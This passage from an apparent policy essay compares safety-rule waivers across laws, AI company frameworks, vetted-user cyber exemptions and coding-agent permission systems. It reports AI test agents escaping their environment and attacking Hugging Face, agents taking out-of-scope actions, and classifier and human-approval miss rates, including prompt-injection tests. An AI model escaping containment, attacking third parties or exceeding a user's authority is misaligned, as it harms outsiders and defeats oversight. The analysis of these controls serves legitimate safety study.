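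An Article 46 authorisation lasts for a limited period while the company finishes the assessment, which it must do without undue delay. The Act does not set a maximum number of months. The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so the company still has to comply with them even though it hasn't yet proved this in the usual way. M-25-21 allows more, because a chief AI officer can waive the testing itself.

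How much the exception matters depends on who does the assessment. For most kinds of high-risk system, the company checks its own product, with no outside body involved. The authority would then be waiving paperwork that the company controls, and might even learn more about the system from the request than it would have otherwise.

In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities can use a system first and request permission during or after its use. If the market authority refuses, they must stop using it immediately and discard all the results. This gives them a reason to use a system without prior permission only when they expect approval. But discarding the results doesn't undo actions already taken because of them, such as an arrest.

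The national authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states of each authorisation, leaving out sensitive police data. The authorisation stands unless somebody objects within 15 days. If somebody does, the Commission consults the country and decides whether the authorisation was justified. The authority must withdraw it if it was not. None of the other waivers in the table below lets an outsider overturn it.

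| | M-25-21 | Directive 3000.09 | EU AI Act, Article 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may waive | The agency's chief AI officer | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | The national market authority |
| Grounds | More risk overall, or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations | Urgent military need | Exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting life |
| Time limit | None, but the officer certifies the waiver yearly | None | A limited period, while the assessment continues |
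| Who is told | OMB and the public | Congressional defence committees | The Commission and other member states |
| What stays in force | Any practice not waived | The legal review | The substantive requirements |

### Laws on changing a company's own policy

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, instead leaves most of the content of the rules to the companies. Its main duties apply to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it deals with catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. A developer that doesn't follow its framework breaks the law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for this penalty.

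A company may change its framework at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material", so the company is the first to judge whether a change qualifies. A company could also change a rule, do what the old rule forbade the next day, and publish the new rule a month later. Until then, the action would look like a violation to outsiders. Anthropic's own promise to publish changes by the day they take effect is stricter.

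SB 53 has no procedure for one-off exceptions. It excuses an inaccurate statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but it does not similarly excuse breaking the framework. Suppose a company expects to finish a round of tests three days late, as Anthropic did in 2024. It can break its framework and risk a penalty, or lengthen the interval for everyone and publish a reason. The second choice is legal and takes almost no effort. A company can avoid this problem by writing a waiver procedure into its framework. An approved exception would then comply with the framework, and the company would have to follow the procedure.

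New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden a company to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law, including the duty to publish and justify material changes. They also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The ban would have limited how far a company could weaken its own rules, but the amended act mostly requires the company to explain its changes.

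The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework and of any update within five business days. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation. At least once a year, a signatory must check whether it followed its framework, and list and explain any instances where it did not. If it expects to depart from the framework again, it must write a plan to fix the problem. The yearly list is closer to a deviation record than anything in the American laws, but the company writes it after the event and doesn't need anyone's approval before departing from its framework.

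### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI responded to these laws by writing a second policy alongside its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it calls its official framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond legal requirements.

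Several executives, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel, can propose changes to the new framework, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material changes to a committee of its Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but does not say that either must approve them. It promises to publish the changes and their justifications within 30 days, the maximum California allows. It also promises a remediation plan if it finds it has not followed the framework, but only for the purposes of the EU Code.

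The framework contains no waiver procedure. But when OpenAI decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons "may no longer hold". This is a good idea, and the sample deviation record from MISRA lacked such an entry.

Having two policies creates a gap in the law's coverage. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was also adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, so the change was not simply a relaxation. But OpenAI treats its other policy as its legal framework, so California's duty to justify material changes presumably doesn't apply to the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI could weaken the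 thresholds that matter most to its decisions without explaining why to the state.

### Allegations that OpenAI broke its own rules

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first OpenAI model that the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework required special safeguards at this level to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had apparently released the model without these safeguards.

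OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI said it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but that it had no definitive test and relied on substitute measures. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks alone. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

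OpenAI may have been right about what it originally meant, but it published its interpretation alongside a model that the interpretation exempted from a requirement. This had the effect of a waiver, without a separate approver or an end date. The same clarification would have been much more convincing if OpenAI had published it a few months earlier. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling on the allegation has followed.

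The Midas Project made a second set of accusations in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the group counted at least three violations in 2026. Under the new framework, OpenAI was supposed to place its models in risk tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control. It published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, for GPT-5.6 itself or for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law and pointed to its published Preparedness Framework evaluations, which do not cover loss of control.

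The framework's wording makes this accusation harder to prove than it sounds. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", but doesn't explicitly promise to publish the tier numbers, and it has defined no tiers for harmful manipulation. However, OpenAI does say that it publishes details of its risk assessments when a model launches, and that it currently estimates the risk of losing control. The lack of any such assessment is therefore stronger grounds for complaint than the lack of a tier number.

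On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with its models. It also alleges that OpenAI told the public it kept these tests under strict control, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the first allegation is true, OpenAI had a standing exemption from safeguards for the models that most needed supervision.

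According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. In August, OpenAI had acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, and said it was adding stricter isolation and more monitoring. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state describing the company's replies to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information".

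The complaint's first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53, so the case is not a clear test of SB 53. One possible reason is that OpenAI's published framework mainly covers models it has deployed, whereas the agents ran on experimental ones, so OpenAI had made no promise about them that it could break. Unfair-competition law also covers misleading statements to the public.

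The penalties also differ. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for one serious breach of SB 53. But California courts can also count violations by the number of people misled, which could make the total far larger. The state is also seeking a court order to end the practices, which would probably matter more than the fine to a company of this size.

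### Does publicity make rules vaguer?

Supporters of public reporting expect it to deter weak waivers, because an official who has to publish a reason will think harder before granting an exception and may refuse one that would look foolish in print. The very small number of federal waivers is consistent with this, but equally consistent with officials avoiding the word "waiver" and instead reclassifying the system or leaving the requirement unmet. The examples from NASA and the Department of Energy suggest that at least some of this avoidance happened.

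If an AI company can be punished only for breaking promises it chose to make, its lawyers will advise it to promise less, or to use wording that nobody can check, such as OpenAI's "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tied safeguards to a named level of risk, which let the Midas Project identify an apparent breach within days. The later document, which OpenAI wrote with the law in mind, gives critics less to check.

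This suggests, but does not prove, that the law caused the vagueness. The older framework predates SB 53, yet OpenAI called it ambiguous. The newer one also had to satisfy two legal systems, which tends to produce general language. Anthropic did not list the risk of a fine among its reasons for loosening its policy in February 2026.

The fines are also too small to give companies much reason to make vague promises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes 20 promises that outsiders can check and has a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year. It should expect one violation a year, costing at most $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that the main duties cover. Making half the promises too vague to check would save it at most $500,000 a year. The risks of bad publicity and other lawsuits are stronger reasons to be vague,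 and they would exist without SB 53.

Publishing exceptions seems to work best when the organisation that reports them did not write the rule. Federal agencies can't make the seven minimum practices vaguer, so they can evade them mostly by deciding which systems the practices cover. An AI company controls both the wording and the coverage of its own rules. The EU Code limits this somewhat by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

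Lawmakers could also make precise promises less risky. If a company writes "we will test every three months" and reports a three-day delay, it has admitted a violation, but the same delay wouldn't violate a promise that says "we will test regularly". California's penalties depend on severity, so the attorney general could announce that a departure will count as minor if the company recorded it beforehand, got an independent person's approval, set a time limit and published it promptly.

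## Exemptions from misuse safeguards for vetted users

AI companies grant exceptions to some customers as well as to themselves. Classifiers can't identify who typed a request, so they block some vaccine researchers along with would-be attackers. Security work has the same problem. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that finding a flaw in a program takes the same reasoning as writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in.

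The companies know that their safeguards also block legitimate users. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, although anyone can still use them to review code or patch known flaws. OpenAI admits in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its filters can block legitimate defence. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models.

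The usual answer is to relax the safeguards for users the company has vetted. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to judge these users on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was. It called this vetting a "compensating control", another name for a compensating measure. Anthropic's program for security professionals is separate from its biology exemptions and leaves the biology filters on.

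### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Suppose the motor controller's maker hears of a possible flaw in its product and wants to know whether an attacker could really use it. If Claude refuses to help, the company can apply for an exemption. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access, as they stood in early December 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
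|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised break-in tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer | None |

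The motor company needs only Defense Access. One of its account administrators applies, shows a government photo ID, perhaps takes a live selfie, and gives the company's registration number. The administrator also describes the team's work and confirms that the company protects its accounts, for example by replacing its access keys at least every seven days so that a stolen key works for a week at most.

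Red Team Access requires more evidence. A small testing firm with no industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. A company's in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, and applicants must explain what they can't do at the level below.

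Some uses stay forbidden at every level, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic can also add to the list. In *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, dated 8 December 2026, it announced a block on research into new ways of breaking widely used encryption, including for verified users.

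To compensate for the relaxed filters, Anthropic stores users' data to look for misuse, and by default people review the warnings from its automated checks. Some organisations already have an exemption from data storage for Anthropic's most advanced models, and they can keep it when they join the program. The storage exemption can therefore remove the measure that was meant to make up for the relaxed filters.

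Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies, but mentions no end date for an approval. A yearly check, like the one US agencies must do for their AI waivers, would catch companies that have changed owners or stopped doing security work.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched its scheme in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, and in August divided it into two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Blue, which is for defensive work. Red adds models trained specially for security research. Only organisations can apply for Red, though OpenAI says some individuals have it "as an exception".

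OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, its security skills, their planned work and their identity. It also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. Its published guidance on accepted evidence is less detailed than Anthropic's, so applicants have less idea of what evidence would be enough.

OpenAI's tests show that removing a filter may change very little. In August, it measured how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as writing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, completed 1.5% of them with the normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. Blue access removed the separate filters, but the model still refused because OpenAI had trained it to. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the special model for Red users, completed 95%. An attacker could make the same requests, so these figures don't measure how often the models refused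 wrongly.

The limits that still apply to vetted users have also changed. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) listed credential theft among the activities that safeguards would continue to block for approved users. Three months later, OpenAI published an example in which GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write a tool that accesses protected browser data, which the previous cyber model had refused to do. An approved tester may well need such a tool, but the example shows that what stays blocked can change with the next version of the model.

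Two features of OpenAI's scheme would be worth copying. After approval, an administrator still has to turn the exemption on for particular people or projects. In the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user then has to switch it on as well. This switch marks where somebody is using an exception, as the keyword "unsafe" does in Rust.

Exemptions also differ in whether they cover stronger models. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. Even organisations with Red need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic's levels include new models as they come out, so an applicant whom Anthropic judged safe with one model may get a much more capable one without another review, although Anthropic can still adjust the safeguards on it.

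OpenAI controls access through identity checks, account security, monitoring, legal declarations and limits on approved uses. Since September, individual users have needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. By default, requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from approved networks, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (Riley, 2026). OpenAI tells users to stay within their approved scope, but its help page does not explain how the company would withdraw an approval.

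OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets that a researcher has authorised. It tested this by giving the model a hard task surrounded by other systems that were easy to break into. Riley reports that without special instructions, the model attacked one of those systems in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. With such instructions, it never did. This reduces the danger that a model exceeds an honest user's orders, but not the danger that a dishonest user names someone else's system as the target.

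### Approving a person instead of a request

An exemption from a misuse safeguard covers requests that nobody has written yet, so the approver can't read them before deciding. This differs from a deviation record, which covers a known violation in code that the approver can read first.

If 75 people with Red Team Access each send 40 requests a day (an invented figure), one approval covers 60,000 requests in a month of 20 working days. If automated monitoring flags one request in 200, someone has to read 300 requests that month from that customer alone.

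| | Deviation record | Exemption for a vetted user |
|---|---|---|
| What the approver judges | A particular violation and the alternatives to it | The applicant's identity, skills and planned work |
| What the approval covers | Violations that reviewers can find and list | Any later request within the permitted kinds of work |
| Compensating measures | Precautions chosen for that violation | Account security and monitoring for all the user's requests |
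| When someone checks the details | Before approval | After the request, if monitoring flags it |

In September 2026, before Anthropic introduced the three levels, its approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limited the exemption to the uses that the customer had described. But Anthropic also told the customer in the email that Claude would no longer block dual-use security work from that account by default. The customer could therefore use Claude for dual-use work that the exemption did not cover, and Anthropic had to rely on monitoring to notice it.

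Monitoring cannot always distinguish an authorised test of a client's network from an attack on a stranger's, because both can involve the same requests. The difference is whether the network's owner agreed, and the conversation may contain no evidence of that beyond the user's word.

Vetting can still reduce the risk a great deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 50 applicants for help with exploits is malicious, and that vetting rejects 95% of the malicious applicants and 20% of the honest ones. Of every 10,000 applicants, it would approve 10 malicious and 7,840 honest ones, so about one approved user in 785 would be malicious. It would also refuse 1,960 honest people. Vetting can't catch an employee who turns dishonest later or a thief who takes over an approved account, which is why both companies emphasize account security so much.

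Reviewing every request in advance would be closer to MISRA's procedure, but it would make the models useless for much of this work, because somebody responding to an attack can't wait a day for each answer. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the general exemption for common work and require a short record for the most dangerous requests, naming the target and the person who authorised the test. OpenAI already does something similar with the security companies that use its cyber models on customers' systems. The safeguards there can include defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight.

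### Complaints from honest users

In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for easy security improvements in a product the developer works on. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. The developer looked at the exemption for vetted users and objected to waiting several business days, handing over an ID or passport and losing any exemption from data storage, with no guarantee of approval. The developer also objects that criminals don't apply for permission. The developer instead used GLM 5.3, an openly downloadable model, to confirm the flaw, help fix it and check the repair.

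Anthropic has answers to some of these concerns. In October, it aimed to decide on applications within seven business days, and it has since cut the target for Defense Access to two days. An outside company, Persona, holds the applicant's ID and selfie. Anthropic says it can view the records there but keeps no copies of the images, though Persona could still leak them. Anthropic stores data to detect misuse once the filters are relaxed. It is preparing an option for eligible organisations to keep that data in cloud storage they control, which should help those worried about trade secrets.

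The complaint about criminals is harder to answer. A safeguard on Claude slows attackers only if Claude can do something that unprotected models can't. An unprotected model was good enough for the developer's flaw, so blocking Claude gave the public little protection, and Anthropic lost an honest user. For a difficult attack on well-defended software, the best models may be far ahead, in which case blocking them protects the public more. Companies could relax the filters for everyone on tasks that freely available models already do well, and vet users only for the rest. They would have to repeat the comparison often, because those models keep improving.

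When honest users leave, the company also can no longer see what they do. The developer's work moved from a monitored model to one that Anthropic could not monitor. This resembles the case of the programmer who disguises a pointer conversion because asking for a deviation is too much trouble.

O'Shei worries instead that large companies get a head start while the volunteers who maintain open-source software have to deal with whatever flaws automated tools find in it. Both schemes partly address this concern because individuals can apply for the lower level. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. But a volunteer working alone can't apply for the higher levels, however important the software is. O'Shei accepts that restricting access gives maintainers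 more time. Whether that is enough depends on how many flaws they can fix before similar models become widely available.

Neither company's description of its scheme gives the number of applications, approvals or refusals, so it is difficult to judge how many honest users lose out. The available figures give only a rough idea of scale. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier program for organisations that run critical software, started with about 50 participants and added 150 in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In April, OpenAI was expanding its scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog.

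Anthropic published one figure for its new block on encryption research, which it expects to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus models. That figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, and most of the other sessions presumably don't involve encryption. The chance of being blocked could be far higher for a mathematician working on number theory, which Anthropic says the block may sometimes catch. A more useful figure would be the share of blocked requests from verified users that were found on review to be permitted. Anthropic already has a form for reporting such mistakes, so it could start by publishing the results of those reports.

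### Exceptions for governments

Approved security teams still have to follow Anthropic's usage policy, which every customer accepts, but some governments have obtained changes to it. In June 2024, Anthropic announced that its contracts with selected government agencies could permit uses that the policy otherwise restricts, such as lawful analysis of foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious hacking and the design or use of weapons.

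In early 2026, the US defence department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that such surveillance violates basic rights and that current models are not reliable enough to control weapons without a human. The department replied that it wanted to do neither, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

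On 27 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic said its priorities were to protect customers from disruption and to help the department make "a smooth transition", and it sued in March.

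On 26 March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public stance. On 8 April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case.

Each side could say that the other was asking for an exception: the department wanted an exemption from Anthropic's usage policy, and Anthropic wanted two exceptions to the principle that the military may use what it buys for anything lawful. Under MISRA, the buyer and the supplier settle such questions before work starts, and the buyer usually insists on strictness. In this case the buyer, the department, wanted looser rules and could punish the supplier for refusing.

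The department's argument has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not a company's management. But the department can waive its own senior review of autonomous weapons, whereas it could not on its own have waived a limit in Anthropic's contract.

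## Permission overrides for AI agents

When an AI company exempts a vetted customer from its filters, it approves a whole class of later requests in advance. Coding agents allow much finer control. The AI model only proposes actions, such as editing a file or running a command, and an ordinary program carries them out. That program can check each action against a list of rules first, and can stop to ask a person.

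### How the permissions work

In Anthropic's Claude Code, a rule can deny an action, allow it or require the user's approval first. The permission mode determines what happens to actions that no rule mentions. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, deny rules block actions in every mode. In Manual mode, the user must approve most file edits, commands and network use. The bypassPermissions mode skips nearly all these approvals. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode unless somebody has chosen another.

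When the program prompts for permission, the user can approve the action once or choose "Yes, don't ask again". A company can also write permission rules and distribute them to all its developers, as Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes.

OpenAI uses two layers of controls on its agent, Codex. The sandbox, a closed-off working area, sets technical limits, such as which folders Codex can write to and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy determines when Codex must ask for permission, for example before it leaves the sandbox. If a user carelessly approves an action inside the sandbox, that action can therefore do only limited damage.

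Employers can lock some of these settings. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from defaults, which they can change during a session. If a user's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex falls back to a permitted value and notifies the user. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex inside the sandbox, and Codex needs approval to contact unfamiliar websites (OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*). Anthropic lets administrators turn off auto mode for a whole organisation, and a project's settings files can't switch on auto mode or bypassPermissions. This limit is sensible because the agent edits project files as part of its work and might otherwise loosen its own permissions.

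The program enforces these rules whatever the model tries to do. A written instruction to the model is much weaker. Anthropic warns that it affects what Claude attempts but not what Claude Code allows. Many developers nevertheless write security rules as instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined such rules in the instruction files that Claude Code reads and estimated that a built-in control could enforce 16.6% of them. This estimate was too high, because human reviewers confirmed only about a third of the matches between rules and controls. Permission rules can't enforce "Never commit secrets", for example, because they don't inspect what a file contains.

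### Counterparts in coding standards

Each of these controls resembles something in MISRA's system:

| Control | Claude Code | Codex | Nearest counterpart in MISRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked action | Deny rule | Action that the employer's requirements rule out | Mandatory guideline |
| One-time approval | "Yes" at a prompt | Approval for one action outside the sandbox | Deviation |
| Standing allow-list | Allow rule or "don't ask again" | Set of trusted commands | Deviation permit |
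| Mode without approval | bypassPermissions | Full Access | Exemption from nearly all the rules at once |
| Setting locked by the employer | Managed settings | Requirements | Restrictions in the buyer's contract |

Permission overrides for AI agents require less of everyone involved than MISRA's deviations and permits do. A one-time approval needs only a click, usually from the person waiting for the work, whereas a deviation needs a written reason and a technical authority's approval. An allow-list entry differs even more from a permit, because it removes the check, while MISRA calls for someone to check every deviation that cites a permit.

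Allow-list entries can also be far broader than they look. An agent allowed to run any Python program can do almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data over the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands (text commands to the operating system) by June 2026, and that such broad rules were common. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions. When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code sets the broadest allow rules aside so that the commands they cover still go through the classifier.

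### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company's later count, in August 2026, was 97%. Anthropic takes these rates as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them, and points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence. If 99.5% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.5% of requests, which is more than Claude Code's users do. Plans are also a poor comparison, because a user may reject a safe plan for being a bad idea.

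Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and they may have trusted the researchers to keep the test environment safe. Real users are probably more careful, but nobody has shown by how much.

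People also hand over more decisions as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, although The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes that increase as small. The figures don't show whether these users have learned which tasks are safe to leave alone or are tired of clicking.

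Developers' accounts suggest that they approve some of agents' permission requests out of fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

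Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without a close look than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Only 20% of all respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so in most cases there would be little to examine after an accident.

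Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of changes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

In one experiment, writing permission rules in advance protected users less than judging each action separately, though it would seem to avoid fatigue. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day, in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 scripted actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who judged every action separately blocked 60% of those seven, while people who first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked about 40%.

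Of the 140 rules that participants in the rule-writing group set, 114 were "ask", which left most decisions until the assistant asked. They usually agreed when it did, and 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead had a person's approval. Some of those approvals were reasonable, since a user is entitled to accept help that they didn't ask for. For example, most people in every group allowed one of the seven actions, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But people in the rule-writing group were the most likely to approve reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment ended, which makes the comparison less reliable.

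### What falling attention costs

The testers' results make it possible to estimate what inattention does. Suppose (with an invented rate) that a team's agents make 20,000 requests in a month and one in 200 is dangerous, so there are 100 dangerous requests. If a reviewer catches a share *c* of them, the number that pass is

100 × (1 − *c*).

| Reviewer | Share caught | Dangerous requests that pass |
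|---|---|---|
| A careful expert (invented figure) | 90% | 10 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 83 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 95 |
| Auto mode's classifier, on the testers' commands | 89% | 11 |

Reviewers let 83 dangerous requests through even when they are fresh, and 12 more when they are tired. Shorter sessions or more breaks would therefore help much less than giving reviewers fewer requests and better information about each.

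A classifier can reduce the number of requests a person has to read. Anthropic found in an earlier test that its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of its employees' harmless actions. At that rate, it would block about 80 of the 19,900 harmless requests, along with 89 of the dangerous ones. A person reviewing only the blocked requests would have 169 to read instead of 20,000, and good reason to read them, since more than half would be dangerous. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different tests. In practice, when an action is blocked, Claude Code usually has the agent look for a safer way, and it turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

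In Anthropic's experiment, asking people as well as using the classifier would have stopped almost no more dangerous commands than the classifier alone. The classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six that it had allowed.

### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment and leans towards blocking. If it would block an action, the second reasons about the action before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because the agent might argue persuasively for something the user never wanted. In a deviation procedure, by contrast, the approver asks the requester to make the best case they can. That works when the approver can check the case and the requester has a reputation to protect.

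The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history.

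Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, attackers hid instructions in material the agent would read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. With no approval checks, 0.09% of attempts succeeded against those models, so the classifier contributed little to this result. The developer Simon Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation of it.

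Independent studies of ambiguous tasks have found much higher error rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 routine but ambiguous jobs, such as cancelling old tasks on a shared computer. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of all the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without review. Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% and Anthropic's 17% measure different things. Their jobs deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and a command to cancel a colleague's task looks just like a command to cancel the user's own.

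*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of three products on the same jobs. The automatic checkers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Stronger models didn't solve the problem. With one stronger model, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24, but only because the model refused to answer when it had to reason about an action, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

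### Stating the scope

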